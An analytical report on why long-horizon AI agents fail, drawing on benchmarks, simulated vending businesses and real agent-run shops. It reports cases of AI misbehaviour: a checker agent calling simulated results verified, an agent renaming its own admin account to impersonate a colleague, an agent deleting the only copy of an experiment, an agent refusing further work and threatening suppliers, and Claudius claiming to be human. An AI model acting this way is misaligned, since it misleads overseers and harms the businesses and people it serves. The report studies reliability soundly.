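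The researchers tested whether a model could keep a running total. They gave it a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The list provided all the knowledge the model needed and the words provided the plan, so the model could fail only in carrying out the plan. A step counted as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, so an early mistake did not automatically make every later step wrong.

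All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, but accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on.

The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the models seeing their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect. But the more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, including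 the largest ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue a text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

This is stronger evidence of compounding than any success curve can provide. The researchers set the number of earlier errors themselves, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't explain the result.

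Thinking models, which reason at length before each answer, did not show the effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for success may have made the models less likely to continue a text in the same vein, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may have helped. Other remedies worked less well. Ordinary models still showed the effect when asked to write out their reasoning. Asking models to recheck the total on every turn helped some of them at first, but the checks used up the limited amount of text a model can take in, and thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

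Most leading agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be weaker in them. But the thinking models avoided it by ignoring their earlier answers, and an agent running a shop often has to rely on its own records. It can get some of the same protection by checking the original source, such as reading the balance from the bank instead of from last week's notes. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks by hand and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

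Deleting old history is a remedy that takes less compute, but the evidence on it is mixed. It helped in the running-total test, where only the latest total matters. But Mittal (2026) found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that success fell faster with task length when models saw a shortened history. That study covers 10,664 runs by nine small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on synthetic tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. The effect presumably depends on whether the deleted text contains something the agent still needs.

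In Mittal's longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The decline may reflect a rising hazard, which Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs also suggests, or it may reflect old errors that persist. If a wrong balance at step 5 also makes the balance at step 6 wrong, accuracy falls over the run even when the agent makes new mistakes at a constant rate. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after an error, which fits the second explanation.

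Another of Mittal's tasks avoids the problem by scoring only the final result. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, looking up one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 87% of chains with 8 links. With a constant hazard, it would have finished 76% of chains with 16 links (own calculation), but it finished only 13%. But the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16 links than on 8. All the success rates for this task are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 15 runs.

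Errors also cluster in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs. About three-quarters came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and most of the rest involved repairing software. In the software-repair runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the Terminal-Bench runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

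Some of this clustering could come from differences in difficulty. Suppose steps go wrong 50% of the time in the hardest 5% of runs and 1% of the time in the rest, with errors independent within each run. Across all runs, a step is then wrong 2.3% of the time after a correct step and 37% of the time after a wrong one (own calculation). Comparing runs of the same task removes most of the differences in difficulty. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite such a comparison from Wilson Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026). For the same model and task, a tool call that left the standard path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave it too. So at least part of the clustering seems to be real compounding.

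### A model with repair

To show what correction can achieve, Wang and colleagues use a model with three states. In the sound state, nothing is wrong. In the erroneous state, something is wrong, such as a false stock count, but the agent can still put it right. In the failed state, the run is beyond repair. At each step, a sound agent makes an error with probability q. An agent in the erroneous state recovers with probability r, fails with probability b and otherwise stays where it is. (Earlier sections used q for the share of failures that are terminal and r for a number of runs.)

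The mean time to failure follows from two equations. Let M be the average number of steps that a sound agent lasts, and E the average for an agent in the erroneous state. A sound agent works for 1/q steps on average before it makes an error, so

M = 1/q + E

The agent stays in the erroneous state for 1/(r + b) steps on average, and then returns to the sound state with probability r/(r + b):

E = 1/(r + b) + M × r/(r + b)

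Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for M gives

M = (q + r + b)/(qb)

Wang and colleagues use q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as an illustration. An agent with these values lasts 53 steps on average without correction and 220 if r is 0.25 (own calculations). With correction, it survives five out of every six errors, so on average the sixth error is fatal. Each error takes about 33 steps to occur and about three more to end in recovery or failure.

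The next table shows the hazard per step in the two cases (own calculations).

| Step | No correction, r = 0 | With correction, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 0.45% |
| 51 | 2.5% | 0.46% |
| 101 | 2.8% | 0.46% |
| Long run | 3.0% | 0.46% |

The hazard starts at zero because an agent that starts without errors needs at least two steps to fail, one to make an error and another for the error to become fatal. The hazard then rises as the share of surviving runs that contain an error grows. With correction, that share soon settles at about 9%, because agents repair errors as fast as they make new ones. At each step, 5% of the runs with an error fail, which gives the 0.46% hazard in the table.

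Once the hazard has settled, survival falls exponentially again. Correction raises the half-life from 44 steps to 153 (own calculation), but an agent that works for long enough will still fail. In this model, a long operation therefore behaves as if it had a constant hazard, with a half-life that reflects the agent's repairs.

Surviving a month would require a far lower hazard than the one in the example. At 80 steps per hour of human work, the default in the Half-Life Tax calculator, 160 hours come to 12,800 steps. A 90% chance of surviving them requires a hazard of about 0.0008% per step, about 560 times lower than the example's 0.46% (own calculations). The size of this gap means little, because Wang and colleagues did not measure q, r or b. The formula is more useful for comparing ways to close the gap. Doubling the recovery rate raises the average from 220 steps to 387, halving the error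 rate raises it to 420, and halving b raises it to 407 (own calculations). Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate, which is true for an agent that repairs nothing. An agent that already repairs most of its errors gains about as much from making fewer errors or making them less dangerous.

### How often agents recover

The best evidence on real recovery rates comes from Rahman and colleagues, who had two annotators locate the first mistake in every run. The agent solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% of them it never noticed the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, it caught the mistake on its own only about one time in seven.

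Agents recovered much more often when something in their environment exposed the mistake. In the software runs, agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message revealed the problem. In the command-line runs, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. A shop gets some similar automatic feedback, such as when a bank rejects a card payment or a stock system refuses a negative quantity. Other mistakes produce no signal, because a customer who receives a confusing reply may buy elsewhere without complaining.

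If 72% of errors end in recovery, with q and b as before, the agent lasts 139 steps on average, compared with 61 steps if only 19% do (own calculations). The true recovery rates may be higher, because an agent can repair its first mistake and then fail through a later one. An agent running a shop that stays open also has more time to find an error than one in a benchmark run, which ends at a fixed point. But the three-state model poorly describes the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no single decisive mistake and went wrong gradually.

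Estimating r from the share of wrong steps followed by correct ones would make an agent appear far more resilient than it is, because a correct step doesn't necessarily repair the earlier damage. In the software runs, 60% of wrong steps were followed by a correct one, but the agent may still have been building on the mistake. In 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

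Errors that the agent never notices limit what better repair can do. Suppose the agent never notices 38.5% of errors and repairs the rest at the earlier rate of 0.25 per step. The average time to failure then falls from 220 steps to 88. If the agent improves to fix 95% of the errors it notices, almost at once, the average rises only to 100 steps (own calculations). At that point, an owner would gain much more from an independent stock count that exposes hidden errors than from faster repair of visible ones.

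Wang and colleagues studied why errors go uncorrected by examining 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error completely. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

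These percentages depend on annotations by Anthropic's Claude, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how often human annotators would agree with it on most of the details. For most of the runs, people had separately labelled the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that label in 59% of those runs, although the two labels are defined slightly differently.

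The sample also contains only failed runs. An agent that fully repaired its error would usually have completed the task, so its run would not have been among the 95. The absence of complete repairs therefore doesn't show that agents never make them. Even in this sample, agents in several runs repaired a genuine error and then failed because of a different one.

A sample of successes gives the opposite impression. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained versions of a small model with 8 billion parameters on command-line tasks. In about three-quarters of its successful runs, the model hit a failure and recovered from it, so recovery is a normal part of success even for a weak agent. Rahman and colleagues sampled both successes and failures, so their 30.5% is a better guide to how often agents recover than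 a sample containing only one or the other.

### Voting on every step

A system can also try to prevent errors instead of repairing them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that did this on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER completed all of them without a mistake, using relatively small models that don't reason at length.

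MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move and supplies only the information needed for that move, so the model never sees a long history that might contain errors. It asks for several answers and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. It also throws out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because these often go together with faulty reasoning. If each answer is right with probability p and has a single wrong rival, the right answer wins the vote with probability

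1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error (own calculations).

| Required lead, k | 99% of answers right | 90% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 3 | 34% | effectively zero |
| 4 | 99% | effectively zero |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 14% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 98% |

At 99% accuracy, reaching a four-vote lead takes only about four answers per move (own calculation). In the three-state model, voting lowers q, the rate at which errors enter, so the agent has far fewer errors to repair later.

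This result shows that (1 − e)ⁿ still holds for the system as a whole, but e is now the error rate after the vote rather than the model's own error rate, and a modest number of extra answers can make it extremely small. Meyerson and colleagues had favourable conditions, however. They defined the steps in advance, each move depended only on the current position of the disks, and a program could check whether two answers were identical. Most importantly, voting works only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often.

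When that last condition fails, voting makes an error more likely, because the most common answer is wrong and nearly always wins. If this happens on only one step in 10,000, the system's half-life is about 6,900 steps, however many votes are collected (own calculation). This may be why majority voting helped only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test. They took several answers from a model that had not reasoned first, and it may have repeated the same wrong sum.

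Some of a shop's work meets the conditions. Matching an invoice to an order or calculating sales tax has one right answer, and a program can compare several attempts. Attempts at choosing a supplier or answering an angry customer would rarely match exactly, because those tasks have no single right answer. Voting also can't catch an error in information that all the voters share. If the stock record wrongly shows 500 mugs, ten copies of the agent will all vote against ordering more.

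For this less definite work, an owner could have another model judge the agent's steps, but current judges miss a lot. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in only 27% of the software runs and 32% of the command-line runs. They then trained a small model, Scout, for this job. When Scout picked the best of several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 82% to 90%. To use Scout this way, the owner has to be able to make several complete attempts and discard all but one, which is possible for a product description but not for a week of running a shop.

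### Errors that nobody can take back

An agent can discard an attempt only if the attempt has not yet changed anything outside the agent's control. It can easily correct a wrong stock count or rewrite a draft. It can also correct a wrong price in the online catalogue, but some customers will already have paid it. Once a payment has reached a fraudster or a message has gone to every customer, the agent may be able to ask for the money back or apologise, but it can't undo what it did.

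Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information through the company's chat system. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited for an answer until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have removed its false belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would have kept the wrong name.

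Backups of the agent's own state also can't fix every failure. According to the annotations, returning to the moment before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

Retrying can cause irreversible harm. If a bank carries out a payment but its confirmation gets lost, an agent may conclude that the payment failed and send it again. Wang and colleagues cite two tests of such situations. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In Jiapeng Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every action carried a unique reference number that let the receiving system recognise a repeat. The number has to stay the same on every attempt,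 but an agent writes each request afresh, so a number derived from the request's wording could change and let the duplicate through.

In the three-state model, an irreversible error takes the agent straight from the sound state to the failed one. If this happens with probability d per step, the mean time to failure becomes

M = (q + r + b)/(qb + d(r + b))

With d = 0.001 and the earlier values, the average falls from 220 steps to 183. The larger effect is to limit the gains from better recovery. Even an agent that repairs all its other errors almost immediately would last only about 1,000 steps on average, because one step in 1,000 would still be fatal (own calculations).

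There is little evidence on how large d is in practice. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or outside system. Rahman and colleagues searched their runs for unsafe actions and found 65, of which 75% were irreversible, and agents acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. Some of these runs still counted as successes. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and made room by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. Given the average run lengths, there was about one irreversible unsafe action per 1,600 steps (own calculation). This rate is very rough, because two AI judges disagreed considerably about which actions were unsafe. Most such actions would not close a business. But at this rate an agent would take about eight of them in the 12,800 steps assumed for a month, and for the business to have a 90% chance of surviving the month,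 no more than about one in 76 could be fatal (own calculations).

An owner can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. Suppose payments wait in a queue while the agent takes ten more steps, and at each step it has a 25% chance of finding a mistake that led to a wrong payment. It would then stop about 94% of wrong payments before the money left the account. If 38.5% of the mistakes were ones the agent never notices, it would stop only about 58% (own calculations). The owner would need a separate safeguard for the rest, such as a limit on each payment or a list of approved recipients that the agent can't change.

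## Checking whether failures cluster in rare breakdowns

Spending limits and delayed payments can protect a shop from a single bad decision. But one error often leads to others, so an agent's failures may happen in clusters instead of one at a time. An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are clustered.

### Eight failures at once

Suppose an agent fails on average once per 100 hours of human time, or 1.6 times in a 160-hour month. If the failures are independent, the chance of a month without any is exp(−1.6), or 20%. If they come in bursts of eight, the same average means one burst per 800 hours, or 0.2 bursts per month. The chance of a month without failures is then exp(−0.2), or 82%, and the other 18% of months contain about nine failures on average (own calculations).

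The better pattern for the owner depends on how many failures the shop can absorb in a month. The table shows the chance of staying within that limit (own calculations).

| Failures the shop can absorb | Independent failures | Bursts of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 82% |
| 1 | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 92% | 82% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 82% |

Clustering helps a shop that would close after a single failure, but hurts one that could cope with three or more. For the first shop, clustering only delays closure, because the chance of avoiding every burst over 13 four-week periods is about 7% (own calculation).

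Clustering also means that a tester estimating the chance of a clean month should count bursts rather than individual failures. In the example, dividing total failures by hours worked gives a rate of one per 100 hours, which predicts that four months in five will go wrong. Bursts occur at one eighth of that rate.

### Derailed runs in a simulated business

A breakdown can produce such a burst. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "coherence" to mean acting consistently with one developing picture of the goal and the plan. An agent in a breakdown has lost this coherence and does not soon regain it. The survey leaves open whether any general theory can predict long-run reliability, so the evidence has to come from watching agents work for a long time.

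*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and uses a helper program to fill the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and one person also did the task for five hours.

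| Operator | Mean final net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than the human participant, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. There was only one human run, so we don't know how much human results would vary, though the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely in any number of attempts. Breakdowns were not rare for the weaker models. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without a sale, and the other succeeded.

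Most derailed runs began with the agent assuming that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email. They often came later that day, so the helper program reported that there was nothing to put in the machine. The agent could have recovered by waiting a few hours and checking again.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead concluded that the business had failed. It announced that the business was closing, discovered that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the fee to the FBI as a crime. It then refused to do anything more. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of using its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then wrote to the supplier every day threatening legal action, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

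Each of these runs contains many wrong actions but only one breakdown, and the cost of that breakdown depended mostly on how long it lasted. Models rarely recovered, and some of the money was gone by the time they did. In one run where it recovered, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that the business had failed and did not check its inbox again until after message 1,000, when it realized the goods had arrived.

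### Breakdowns and a full memory

The breakdowns do not seem to come from agents running out of memory. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, although they could also keep notes. If a full window caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped soon after the window filled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after it filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was 0.17.

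That correlation comes from nine averages, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75 (own calculation), so a fairly strong connection is still possible. Backlund and Petersson conclude only that growing input can't be the whole explanation, which the individual gaps support well. They also varied the window for one model, GPT-4o mini, which did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. An owner therefore shouldn't expect extra memory alone to prevent breakdowns.

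### Later models in a longer simulation

Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and its main score is the average final balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a related version of the test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition holds down profits, so this figure isn't comparable with the human estimate, but it does suggest that a leading model of 2026 can keep trading for most of a year, which the models of early 2025 generally couldn't.

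It is much harder to tell how often the newer models break down, because an average can hide a failed run. Five runs that each end with about $11,200 have the same average as four that end with about $14,000 and one that ends with nothing (own calculation), but the second agent would have a one-in-five chance of ruin. Most simulated businesses have this problem. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews half a dozen of them, finds that they score agents mainly by accumulated money, and notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. For an owner, the worst run and the date of each run's last sale would be more useful than the average.

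### Disordered tool use in shorter tasks

A simulation with five runs per model can show what a breakdown looks like but not how common it is. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports a much larger sample of shorter tasks. Ten open models each attempted 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, three times with each of two kinds of agent software, for a total of 23,392 runs.

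With the simpler software, average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones. The longest tasks are different tasks, not continuations of the shorter ones, so the flat stretch at the end doesn't mean that the risk disappears after two hours. Human time is also a poor guide to the length of some tasks for an agent, since a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls. As tasks got longer, scores with partial credit barely changed on document tasks, from 0.74 to 0.71, but fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks.

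Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and take this as a sign that errors come in groups. They compare success on long tasks with the fourth power of success on short ones. For the model Qwen3 30B, the observed rate is lower than this formula predicts, at 22% instead of 33%, but eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted (own calculation). For a given average number of errors, grouping them should also raise success, because it leaves more runs with none. Errors that persist can lower success where an agent would otherwise have repaired them, but a steep fall in success is not in itself evidence of clustering.

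Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect what they call meltdowns. Their program calculates the entropy of an agent's last five tool calls, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread over different tools, and reports a meltdown when it rises above 1.711 bits. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate, at 19% of runs, followed by MiniMax M2.5 at 13%. Seven of the ten models had none.

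These percentages are a weak guide to breakdowns. With a window of five calls, the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits only if the agent has used at least four different tools (own calculation). An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs a test could meet that condition while working sensibly. An agent that repeats one call forever has an entropy of zero, so the detector misses the loop. The test software also stopped any run that made the same call three times within six steps, which would have ended many loops before anyone could study them.

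The results fit this criticism. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, the two models with the most reported meltdowns, also had the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks. Llama 3.1 8B failed about 92% of those tasks with no reported meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues think that strong models attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes spiral. They may be right, but a detector that responds to variety would produce the same pattern. For a shop, simpler alarms seem more promising, such as several days without a sale or the same message sent to a supplier ten times.

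### Breakdowns in real shops

Agents have run a few real businesses for longer than these tasks last. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that an agent ran for about a month in 2025. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. It lost money through ordinary errors, such as selling metal cubes for less than they cost.

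It also had one clear breakdown. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. It then claimed to be a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day and invented a meeting at which security staff had explained everything as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

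One breakdown in about 30 days gives a 95% interval for the breakdown rate of one per 5 days to one per 1,200 days (own calculation). The count also depends on how a breakdown is defined. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Counting this false belief as a second breakdown doubles the estimated rate.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and grew to several machines in three cities. Anthropic's report on it, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a steadier business in which weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius now had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night messaging each other about "eternal transcendence", until stricter prompts stopped this. Anthropic doesn't give the number of such nights or the exact length of the phase. If "sometimes" means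 at least two nights and the phase lasted about 200 days, the rate was at least one per 100 days, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is one per 830 days (own calculation).

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines, apparently including Anthropic's, so its cases may overlap with those of Project Vend. In one case, a single bad policy caused a burst of failures. An agent started a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, so every sale was a failure. It even accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. After someone questioned the offer, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and then cancelled the orders. The report doesn't give the machines' days of operation or the number of breakdowns, so it can't be used to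 estimate a breakdown rate.

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, opened on 10 April with a budget of $100,000, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). Errors in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days. In August, Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found the shop still open and losing money in mid-September.

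If we count the closure as a breakdown and the forgotten policy as a single error, there was one breakdown in 157 days. The true number may be higher, because we are relying on press accounts rather than the operator's log. More than one model may also have run the shop during that time. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, one of the founders says they plan to switch models as better ones appear.

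Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has a shorter record. Its agent, Mona, went live on 18 April (Business Today, 2026), and the café took in over $4,000 in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company on Mona's ordering errors, which included 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. These errors look like separate mistakes rather than a breakdown.

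The table sets out the rates that these accounts allow (own calculations).

| Operation | Days | Reported breakdowns | Rough rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | about 30 | 1 | 1 per 30 days | 1 per 5 to 1 per 1,200 days |
| Project Vend, second phase | about 200 (assumed) | at least 2 | at least 1 per 100 days | at least 1 per 830 days |
| Andon Market | 157 | 1 | 1 per 157 days | 1 per 28 to 1 per 6,200 days |
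| Stockholm café | 14 | 0 | none observed | at most 1 per 4 days |

Without the second phase of Project Vend, for which the breakdown count and the duration are both guesses, the total is two breakdowns in about 201 days. At that rate, an agent has a 76% chance of running for four weeks without a breakdown (interval 37% to 97%, own calculation). This estimate is crude because it pools very different models and businesses, and the interval covers only chance variation.

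### How much people stepped in

People supervised all of these operations. In both phases of Project Vend, people restocked the machines. Anthropic kept a person in charge of purchases in the second phase and acknowledges that the agents needed "a great deal of human support". Staff stopped the agents from signing an illegal contract for onions, and took back control after Claudius announced that a customer had become the company's chief executive. Andon Labs reports "regular intervention", and a person had to approve each purchase. That check blocked a sale of MacBooks for $5 each, which impostors had arranged by copying an employee's Slack profile.

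Andon Market's agent, Luna, makes more of its own decisions, but the store's two full-time workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026). When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs arrange the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

Help of this kind makes breakdowns look rarer and shorter than they would be if nobody were watching. It can also hide how an agent behaves when nobody replies. In one case from the vending machines, customers wanted refunds that people had to process by hand, and the Andon Labs team didn't reply for a while. The managing agent filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear payment crisis" and accumulated meaningless tasks. Such silence was unusual in that trial, but an unsupervised agent would never get a reply.

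Some of the conditions were harsher than normal. Employees at AI companies tried to trick the agents every day, and according to Slashdot, a machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its stock. Ordinary customers would probably try less hard to trick the agents. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the reports don't have enough detail to tell which is larger.

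### A test for clustering

An owner with records from several runs of equal length can look for clustering with two numbers. The first is m, the mean number of failures per run, and the second is A, the share of runs with at least one failure. If failures are independent and occur at the same constant rate in every run, A should be about

1 − exp(−m)

A share of months with failures much smaller than independent failures would produce suggests clustering. In the opening example, the mean number of failures per month, m, is 1.6, so about 80% of months should contain a failure if failures are independent. With bursts of eight, only 18% do. The burst size can be calculated from the same numbers. If bursts are independent of each other and A is the share of months with at least one failure, each month contains −ln(1 − A) bursts on average, which is 0.2 here. Dividing 1.6 failures by 0.2 bursts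 gives eight failures per burst.

Most owners will have only a few runs, but strong clustering shows up even in small samples. Suppose ten month-long runs contain eight failures. If each failure is equally likely to fall in any run, the failures will affect between five and six runs on average. The table shows how often chance alone would confine them to fewer runs (own calculations).

| Runs that contain all eight failures | Chance if failures are independent |
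|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 9% |
| 3 or fewer | 0.7% |
| 2 or fewer | 0.01% |

Three affected runs would therefore be good evidence of clustering, but four would not. Most of the real shops above have only one or two failures in total, which is too few for the test to detect clustering.

The owner has to decide in advance what counts as one failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily threats to its supplier could count as one failure or several dozen. It makes sense to record both the individual errors and the episodes they belong to, because the episodes determine how many months are bad and the errors determine how much damage a bad month does.

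The test detects clustering but can't show that rare breakdowns caused it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same result. An owner can reduce this problem by comparing runs of the same business with similar orders.

Human intervention and runs that end early can hide clustering. If a supervisor corrects the first wrong price, the ones that would have followed never appear in the record. If the first failure closes the shop, the run can't contain a second. The owner should therefore mark the months in which people stepped in and repeat the test without them.

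### Copies that fail together

Failures can also cluster across shops. Ten shops that use the same model are prone to the same errors, and they may also share a prompt, a supplier's data and the software that connects the agent to its tools. In Vending-Bench, models from three companies misread delivery dates in the same way, so one supplier with vague emails could derail many shops in a week, even if their owners had chosen different models. The false Slack profile worked because Andon Labs' software showed the agent only a user's name, and any other shop with that software would have had the same flaw.

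Suppose each of ten shops has a 5% chance of breaking down in a given month. The next table compares independent breakdowns with a case where half of that risk comes from a shared cause that stops all ten shops at once (own calculations).

| | Independent | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of breakdowns per month | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one breakdown | 40% | 25% |
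| Chance that all ten break down | effectively zero | 2.5% |

The owner whose shops close for shared causes has more quiet months, but also a 28% chance of losing all ten shops together over 13 periods (own calculation). A reserve that covers two or three closures would be too small for that. Anthropic raises the same concern about whole economies, where many agents built on similar models might fail for similar reasons.

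Shared causes also weaken supervision by a second agent. If an agent makes a disastrous decision 5% of the time and an independent checker misses 5% of those, the risk falls to 0.25%. If half of the agent's 5% comes from a blind spot that the checker shares, the risk falls only to about 2.6% (own calculations). Seymour Cash, the manager agent, was supposed to impose discipline on Claudius, but it granted about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes the manager's weaknesses partly to both agents running on the same model. A fixed rule, such as a minimum price in the checkout software, is unaffected by the model's eagerness to please.

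Running many copies at once therefore yields less evidence than the number of copies suggests. In the example where half of the risk is shared, running ten shops for one month gives an owner about as much information about the breakdown rate as two independent shop-months would (own calculation).

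## Showing by trial that the failure rate is low enough

An owner who wants evidence that an agent can run a shop alone has to count independent months of operation. To have a 90% chance of getting through four weeks of one person's work (160 hours of human time) without a terminal failure, the agent must average at most 0.00066 terminal failures per hour. How many months without a terminal failure would show that the rate is that low?

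### The rule of three

If an agent has a constant failure rate λ, it gets through H hours without a failure with probability exp(−λH). The tester looks for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

exp(−λH) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/H ≈ 3/H

At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/H. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n operations. If n is above 30, the rule puts the risk per operation at no more than about 3/n.

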